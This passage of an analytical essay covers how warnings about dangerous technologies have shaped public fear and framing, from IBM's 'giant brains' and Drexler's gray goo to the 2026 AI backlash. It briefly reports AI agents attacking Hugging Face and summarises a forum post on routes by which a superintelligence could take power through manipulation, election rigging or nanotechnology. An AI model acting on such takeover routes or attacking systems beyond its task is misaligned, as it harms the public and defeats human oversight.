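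Some technologies are easier to develop in secret than others. Rees noted that a hydrogen bomb is hard to make in secret, but that millions of people will be able to misuse biotechnology. The most powerful AI systems are currently closer to the bomb, because training one takes large data centres of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on the computation used in training, at least for a while. If researchers learned to train dangerous systems with a few hundred ordinary computers, Drexler's objection would become much stronger.

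### When warnings attract competitors

Warnings about a dangerous technology sometimes reach people who would want to use it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily such weapons could be made. Western officials had been saying this to get their own governments to prepare.

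Well-meaning people can respond in a similar way. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, some people who heard Yudkowsky's warnings about AGI concluded that they should build it themselves. Safety work can also speed up AI development. Safety researchers helped develop a way to train AI with human feedback, which then made chatbots helpful enough to attract a huge number of customers.

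These cases show that attention can speed up a technology, but not that it does more harm than silence. The same warnings persuaded other people to study how to control AI, and somebody would probably have founded a company like OpenAI eventually. Governments can also prepare without much publicity. A health ministry can stockpile vaccines and improve its laboratories without announcing which weapons are easy to make.

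A belief that the technology is inevitable may do more to attract competitors than a belief that it is dangerous. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences, even if the belief is false. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to build a dangerous technology, and each scores the possible results like this:

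| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We build** | 8 | 4 |

Both countries' first choice is that neither builds, but each fears being the only one without the technology. If *p* is the chance that the other country builds, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average and building is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, so building is better when *p* is more than one third. A president who puts the chance at 25 per cent should hold back. If advisers persuade her that the other side will almost certainly build, she should build too. If the other president hears the same advice and follows it, both predictions will come true.

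In this situation, Drexler's claim that the technology will come could help bring it about. His supporters could answer that the scores are too optimistic. A government that hoped to dominate the world might score building alone at 12, and would then build regardless of what it expected its rival to do. Even governments that preferred mutual restraint would need a way to check that the other side was keeping its word.

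*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) offers a little evidence about whether people who see danger in AI want restraint. It reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries, who rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

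People who saw more risk in AI supported these uses slightly more, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. With other attitudes taken into account, each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk went with an extra 0.10 points of support. Perceived benefits had a much stronger link with support, at 0.45 points. The link with risk also appeared for the fully autonomous weapon alone, although this was the least popular use in every country.

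Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may think that if AI is dangerous and rival countries are building it, their own country needs it too. Security scholars call this a security dilemma, because each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. Alternatively, people who consider AI important may expect it to be both dangerous and useful. Respondents answered the survey only once, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations or establish that worry about AI causes support for military AI.

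Some people also tend to give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about, which could produce a small link between unrelated answers. Confidence in international rules was also associated with more support for military AI, by the same 0.10 points, again contrary to the researchers' prediction. The risk scale combined threats to human existence with job losses and voter manipulation, so a high score may not mean that a person fears catastrophe.

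Researchers could test the security dilemma directly by asking some people to imagine that inspectors have confirmed that every rival country has stopped developing military AI, and others to imagine that the rivals are speeding up. If worried people want their own country to stop in the first case and to build in the second, warnings about AI would be less likely to start a race when they come with a credible plan for mutual restraint.

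### Preparing for the wrong thing

People may also prepare early but for the wrong danger. Britain had been planning for a pandemic for years before Covid-19, although Rees blames the poor response on neglect. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The plans were for influenza. Planners treated its spread as inevitable, concentrated on coping with it, and thought too little about how to stop it.

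The same could happen with a technology nobody has built yet. An engineer who designed defences against machine minds in 1986 might have pictured a single computer following hand-written logical rules. Those defences would do little against thousands of copies of a program trained on human writing and running in data centres around the world.

In the earlier example, suppose that preparing now has only a 30 per cent chance of suiting the technology that arrives. It would then lower the risk by an average of 0.003 instead of 0.01, and would be worth doing only if the loss exceeded about 333 times the cost of preparing. Waiting until the technology's form is clear would avoid preparing for the wrong one, but might not leave enough time to prepare. If there is a 60 per cent chance of enough time, waiting lowers the risk by an average of 0.006, twice as much as preparing now, but if the chance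 is only 10 per cent, it lowers the risk by 0.001, a third as much.

The choice therefore depends largely on how much warning people expect. Someone who thinks AI will improve gradually, with small accidents long before any large one, has a good case for waiting, but someone who expects a sudden leap does not. Waiting is different from ignoring the technology, because somebody has to watch for warning signs and be ready to act on them. A government that has decided to wait should be able to say who is watching and what would make it act.

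Some early work is useful even when the forecast is wrong in its details. Before Covid-19, scientists studying MERS, another coronavirus, learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. They did not know which virus would come next, but vaccine designers used the same method against Covid-19 within weeks. Rees worried that electricity grids, air traffic control and international finance, which depend on each other, could fail together. A hospital can better protect itself against a grid failure by installing its own generator, without predicting whether a solar storm, a criminal or an AI system will cause the failure.

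The objection is also weaker for AI than it was in 1986, because people can now study systems that exist. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, a company could see that it should isolate its test systems from the internet, even without a theory of superintelligence. More capable systems may fail in ways nobody has seen, and precautions designed for today's agents may not contain them. But a company that has practised shutting down a runaway agent will at least know who has the authority to do it.

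## How public fear has changed the way technologies are presented

People who sell or study a technology may respond to public fear by changing its framing, meaning the words and examples they use to present it and the aspects they emphasize. Customers will form different ideas of what a machine might become if a company calls it an electronic brain rather than a fast calculator. The public loses nothing if the calmer description is also more accurate, but a less accurate one gives people a comfortable reason not to believe in the danger. People who accept it are trusting somebody who ought to know, so they are not in denial.

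### IBM and the "giant brains"

When the US Army showed reporters the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in February 1946, newspapers called it a "giant brain". In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin argued that such reporting gave the public an exaggerated idea of computers.

In 1963, Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, surveyed 3,000 American adults and found two common attitudes toward computers. The first was that they were useful tools, and the second was that they were awesome thinking machines that might act on their own. The two attitudes were unrelated, so people who admired computers as tools were no less likely to find the idea of thinking machines unsettling. A sales department would therefore have had good reason to promote computers for tasks like payroll and avoid describing them as machines that think.

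According to two histories of AI, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), IBM changed how it presented its computers. In the late 1950s Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, supervised widely publicised IBM programs that played checkers and chess and proved geometry theorems. In Crevier's account, shareholders asked the company's president, Thomas J. Watson Jr., why he was spending research money on "frivolous matters", and the marketing staff noticed that "thinking machines" frightened customers. An internal report of about 1960 recommended ending broad support for AI. IBM closed the programme, and its staff began telling people that computers can only do what they are told.

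Only one of these complaints involves fear. Shareholders who call research frivolous think it wastes money, and they would be unlikely to call something frivolous if they expected it to overpower them.

### How good the evidence about IBM is

IBM's withdrawal is better documented than the reason for it. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (National Research Council, 1999) confirms that the company's interest declined and that the internal report strongly opposed broad support. It does not mention frightened customers or angry shareholders. But it relies mainly on published accounts and interviews and uses few original records, so this omission is weak evidence against Crevier's explanation.

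Both histories draw on interviews about events decades earlier, and the people interviewed did not always share the historian's interest in dread. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes J. C. Shaw, who helped write one of the first theorem-proving programs. Shaw told McCorduck that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, rather than as the threat portrayed in science fiction. Shaw did not work for IBM, so his recollection does not contradict McCorduck's account of the company.

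Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, worked at IBM. In a 1983 talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, he recalled that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer "wasting company time playing checkers", so he did much of the work in his own time. He got access to computers partly because his program was useful for testing new ones, and he once kept four running learning experiments for most of the night. His account covers the years before the supposed change of message, but it fits the shareholders' complaint better than the customers'.

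Retellings have also embellished the story. IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, says that the Dartmouth researchers announced that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and that orders for the IBM 701 then stopped coming in. Herbert Simon made that prediction in 1965. IBM built only 19 of the 701s and had introduced a successor, the 704, two years before the Dartmouth workshop, so the workshop can't have ruined the 701's sales.

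Customers' fear plausibly contributed to IBM's decision, but the evidence is mostly recollection. The internal report and sales instructions from the period would be much better evidence. Lee's survey cannot settle the question because he conducted it about three years after the decision.

### Was the reassurance true?

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, described three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that people felt inferior, and that people would let them make moral and social decisions. Samuel, by then a consultant to IBM's director of research, answered the second. He thought building a working copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also said a machine could do nothing until somebody showed it how, so people would always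 have to understand more than the machine did.

Yet Samuel's own program now beat him consistently. He had programmed it to remember positions and improve its judgement of them, without telling it which moves would win. "Computers can only do what they are told" is true of such a program in the sense that it follows its instructions, but a customer who heard only that sentence would not expect the program to beat its author.

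Samuel seems to have believed what he said. He had made a similar argument in the journal *Science* in 1960, replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about machines that learn. IBM had not made him hide his ambitions. In a 1962 paper he predicted that people would be able to program machines to "outperform man in most forms of mental activity", and added that the limitation was in man. His hopeful conclusion and his reassuring one both came from the idea that progress depended on what people understood.

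For decades IBM's reassuring slogan was also closer to the truth than the enthusiasts' forecasts. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1964 Samuel predicted that computers would learn from experience and converse freely by 1984, but in his 1983 talk he said that he had "completely missed the mark".

IBM's withdrawal probably hurt IBM more than it hurt the field. From 1962 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded AI research on a much larger scale, mainly at universities. The public also kept hearing about thinking machines. *Computers—The Machines We Think With*, a popular book of the early 1960s, still used the phrase.

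### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned about assemblers that could copy themselves. He imagined one floating in a bottle of chemicals and building a copy every 1,000 seconds, with each copy doing the same. After 36 doublings, or ten hours, there would be about 69 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals had not run out long before. Outside the bottle, a tough enough replicator might use living things as raw material and spread too fast for anyone to stop it, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". Joy's *Wired* essay of 2000 and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought similar fears to a much larger audience.

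Meanwhile, governments began spending heavily on nanotechnology, though mostly not on Drexler's kind. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in 2000, defined the field as work on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size, which included coatings, new materials and smaller computer chips. In 2003 Congress authorised $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's goal, but the final law required a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them.

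In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), Drexler wrote that the leaders of the funding coalition tried to exclude his version of nanotechnology from the definition of the field, partly because they worried that public concern about its dangers would interfere with their funding. If he was right, officials had a motive to call assemblers impossible whether or not that was true.

But the broader meaning of the word is older than the funding programme. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, found that the director of a national laboratory at Cornell used "nanotechnology" for very small devices made by the methods of the chip industry, while a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it for the synthesis of complex molecules. Both men were describing work that they and their colleagues already did. When the government later offered money for nanotechnology,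 scientists in many fields could apply without anyone having to redefine the word to calm the public.

### What the chemists objected to

Some scientists dismissed Drexler without giving technical reasons. Philip Barth of Hewlett-Packard called him "a flake", and the Princeton chemist Kurt Mislow compared his work to science fiction. People who complain of denial often point to responses like these.

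But others gave reasons. Garfinkel, a journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, set out several in 1990:

- **Flexibility.** Drexler drew molecules as rigid gears and rods. The MIT chemist Robert Silby replied that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like parts of an ordinary machine.
- **Stickiness.** A single atom reacts with almost anything it touches. A robot arm could probably pick one up, but letting go might take more energy than the machine had.
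- **Selectivity.** Proteins can hold fragments of molecules, but each protein usually holds only one or two kinds. An arm that could hold any fragment would be far harder to make.
- **Finding the parts.** An assembler could not see atoms. Light with a short enough wavelength would be X-rays, which the machine could not produce or focus. Living cells avoid the problem because molecules collide at random until the right ones meet, but Drexler wanted more precision than that.

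Drexler replied in the same magazine. He agreed that a single chemical bond would be too weak to serve as a bearing, and proposed sliding surfaces instead. He also admitted that "atom by atom" was a loose description, because assemblers would usually position small reactive groups of atoms, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the workpiece. He thought it a fallacy to judge the idea by its admirers' excitement, though he advised people to be especially sceptical of ideas that others seem to want to believe.

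The chemists' objections do not look like a reaction to gray goo, because they apply equally to pleasant uses of nanotechnology, such as a tiny submarine that would travel through the blood and remove disease. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, was enchanted by that idea but rejected the mechanical design. His version was a large molecule, with an antibody to find a cancer cell and a piece of snake venom to cut the cell up. He wanted the benefit and still doubted the machinery, as one would expect if his technical doubts were sincere.

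The chemists did have another motive. James Nowick, then finishing a doctorate at MIT, complained that chemists were "getting the short end of the stick" and needed spokespeople who could win public interest and funding. Resentment of Drexler, an outsider who attracted attention without doing experiments, could have made them harsher. But that resentment had no bearing on whether molecules are rigid, and Drexler answered their arguments on the merits.

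His forecasts later gave people another reason for doubt. In 1992 he told Senator Al Gore that major, large-scale applications within fifteen years "would not be surprising", but they had not arrived by 2007.

### "You have scared our children"

The best-known dispute took place in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a co-winner of a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. The stickiness objection was much like the one Garfinkel had reported thirteen years earlier.

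Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes build molecules without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which severely limits what they can make. He asked how a machine like that could produce steel or a silicon chip. Drexler said his machines would bring reactive molecules together mechanically, unlike enzymes in water. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together was not enough to control how they reacted.

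In his final letter to Drexler, Smalley described speaking to several hundred school students in Texas about nanotechnology and then reading thirty of their essays. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the students were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. He asked other chemists to help him show children that no such robots would exist.

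Smalley's case is much better evidence than IBM's that fear affected how someone presented a technology, because Smalley said so himself. It does not show that fear produced his technical opinion, since he may have first concluded that assemblers were impossible and then been angry that children were losing sleep over them. But his promise to the children went further than the science supported. In 2006 the National Research Council report *A Matter of Size* said that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would eventually be able to do. It neither endorsed Drexler's plans nor declared them impossible.

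The technical objections therefore explain the chemists' disbelief better than fear does. Fear explains more about the timing and tone of the public argument, and perhaps about Congress's wording. If assemblers cannot work, the government saved money by ignoring them and the students had nothing to fear. If assemblers can work, the change of framing may have delayed both their benefits and preparation for their dangers.

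### From roaming machines to factories

Drexler changed his own presentation too. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needs self-replicating machines to get the benefits of nanotechnology. A factory could contain vast numbers of tiny tools fixed in place, which together might make the parts for another factory. None of the tools could feed on natural materials or copy itself on its own. Phoenix and Drexler said governments could and should ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator. That year Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

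This differed from IBM's response because the machine changed along with its description. The 2004 design leaves out the parts that would make gray goo possible, whereas calling a computer a calculator doesn't change the computer. Drexler had already described factory-like systems in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, so the design was not just a reply to critics.

Phoenix and Drexler still considered nanotechnology dangerous, but they worried more about military competition than about gray goo, because they thought people would find it easier and more rewarding to build weapons. Drexler's frightening image of gray goo had drawn attention to nanotechnology, but had focused it on what he now considered a lesser danger.

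### AI without a single mind

Drexler noticed in 1986 that framing matters for AI as well. In *Engines of Creation* he distinguished technical AI, which would design things, from social AI, which would deal with people. He remarked that the idea of machines designing machines upset people less than that of machines with general intelligence. A program that designs a better engine doesn't seem to compete with anyone as a person, even if it could change the world more than a chatbot could.

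In 2019 Drexler published a long report that presented advanced AI as a collection of services. One service might translate text, another design aircraft and another check proofs. Together they could do whatever a general intelligence could, including develop new services, but no single system would have broad goals. *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a review of the report, compares this to his change of mind about nanotechnology, when he came to favor factories over machines that copy themselves. The report similarly replaced an AI that improves itself with services that develop other services.

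The review gives curing cancer as an example. In the design Drexler wanted to avoid, somebody tells one powerful system to cure cancer and lets it decide how. It might choose a solution people would hate, such as freezing the patients. In his design, people use AI to divide the problem into smaller tasks and check each one before going on. This could delay a cure by hours or months, which the reviewer thought most people would accept.

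Nothing in this account suggests that Drexler was avoiding a frightening idea. The reviewer says he did not dispute that AI might improve suddenly and fairly soon, that it is hard to give a system human values, or that a self-improving agent would be dangerous. Drexler also warned that accidents, abuse and economic disruption could arrive faster than people expected. He admitted there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

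The reviewer did think the new framing would sound better to AI researchers. If safety writers stopped describing ordinary AI research as a step towards catastrophe, researchers would have less reason to resist safety work. By this reasoning, a less threatening description can make people take a danger more seriously, because they can accept the warning without condemning their own careers.

Drexler's plan assumed that fairly responsible organisations would develop AI services well before anyone else could build equally powerful AI, and the reviewer considered this one of its weakest points. The incentives were also less clear than with nanotechnology, where the factory was safer and had few disadvantages. An AI agent that acts on its own might be more useful than a set of tools that waits for instructions. Companies have since built such agents, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face.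 Their tasks may still be limited, so this does not refute the whole plan, but developers have found it worthwhile to supervise AI systems less than Drexler recommended.

### Should warnings mention nanotechnology?

People who warn about AI have also argued over which examples to use. For years, many of them said that a superintelligence might take over by designing tiny self-replicating machines. The forum post *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI") asked whether this example did more harm than good. Its author, who worked in materials science, found it easy to believe in AI more intelligent than people but hard to believe in machines that could arrange atoms at will. The author wrote that such talk set off "every crackpot alarm" and was nervous about showing the literature to colleagues.

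The post suggested that an AI system could gain power in less exotic ways, by manipulating people, rigging elections and making allies, as ambitious humans have always done. Some readers agreed that nanotechnology was an unnecessary detail. Others replied that it was just one of many examples, and that living cells prove that molecular machines can exist. A critic answered that cells also show the limits of such machines, since cells make mistakes, need constant energy and build with a few dozen standard parts.

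Both sides had a point about probability. Suppose a superintelligence has four possible routes to power, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. A story that depends entirely on nanotechnology has only a 20 per cent chance of being right, so it makes the danger sound less likely than it is. But dropping nanotechnology from the list would reduce the total only to 49 per cent. If the nanotechnology route has a 1 per cent chance, as the post's author might estimate, dropping it barely changes the total and removes the part that sounds absurd.

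This proposal was meant to keep the warning and make it more credible. IBM's salesmen, if the story about them is right, had wanted customers to stop thinking about the danger, whereas the post was meant to get physicists to start thinking about it. The post also assumed that physicists would reject the example because they knew some physics, not because they were afraid.

### Did the warnings cause the backlash?

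By 2026 some of the most frightening descriptions of AI came from the companies that made it. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In February he compared AI's progress to a tsunami on the horizon that people were explaining away as "just a trick of the light" (Fortune, 2026).

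Soon after Amodei complained that people were not worried enough, his rivals accused him of alarming them too much. In April Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei was fuelling the public's negative view of AI. He worried that this view was adding to opposition to data centres and would make America lose its lead. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of using fear to obtain regulations that only Anthropic could easily meet, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026).

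Amodei replied on 15 August. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but did not think that warnings about risks from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. He said that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", for reasons that go back decades. He thought that a cheerful advertising campaign would fail because most people now regard the promise that AI will cure cancer as deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

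Amodei has an interest in this answer, just as Baker, an investor, has an interest in blaming him. The opponents' complaints are better evidence of what caused the backlash. According to a September *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios (2026), the backlash had until then centred on jobs, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres. CNBC counted 48 data centre projects, worth more than $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. If warnings about extinction had caused the backlash, we would expect opponents to have talked more about extinction.

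Amodei's warnings about employment are harder to excuse from blame, because jobs were among the public's main complaints. He had predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, notes that he later described AI as multiplying what workers produce, and that Altman changed his message similarly, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Both men may have come to read the evidence differently. But if they still expected heavy job losses and only stopped saying so, workers lost a warning they could have used when choosing what to study.

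Other observers also attribute opposition to AI to distrust. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun describes a coalition of labour unions, environmentalists, social conservatives and others who see AI as the latest way for billionaires and corporations to concentrate power. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the columnist Michelle Goldberg, who thinks Americans dislike AI more than people elsewhere because they know their government is too slow to handle it. These are interpretations by commentators, who did not measure what caused people's opinions.

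Distrust could also change how people interpret a warning. Suppose a water company announces that its new pipes carry a small risk of poisoning. Customers who trust the company may be glad it is being careful. Those who don't will hear that it plans to poison them for profit. The September column describes a similar problem for AI companies: when they say their product could become dangerously powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it.

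An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask people to vote on a proposed data centre after reading either a company's warning about AI, its promise of medical cures, or a plain description of the building. If Baker is right, the warning should reduce support and the promise should increase it. If Amodei is right, neither should change the vote much, but reading about a cure that doctors had already used on patients should. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe increase concern about catastrophe, but they did not show whether that concern turns people against a building in their town.

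### The airlines' rule

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (2026), the journalist Catherina Gioino suggests that even promising safety can frighten people. Gioino reports that by the 1930s American airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, since these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to an aviation security expert Gioino cites, this persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

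She sees the same mistake in an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks that engineers, investors and corporate customers see Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, but that the public remembers the tombstones.

The comparison is persuasive about advertising but much less so about warnings in general. Airlines removed danger from their posters, but they still had to give safety briefings, and governments investigated crashes and published the results. A passenger loses little when an advertisement leaves out the mountains, because someone else must make sure the aircraft can fly over them. AI has no equally developed system of inspection. If AI companies stopped discussing the dangers, the public would lose one of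 its few sources of information about models that outsiders cannot yet examine.

Frightening talk does not seem to have driven away Anthropic's business customers the way it supposedly did IBM's. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had passed $11.5 billion by the time of Amodei's reply, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), though customers may have bought its models in spite of the warnings.

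Three weeks after Amodei's reply, warnings did change the political argument. Coxon's resignation message received 142 million views on X, and within two days members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of winning the AI race against China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Amodei had issued similar warnings for years with much less effect. The resignation was not the only cause of the change, since the summer's attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed Washington.
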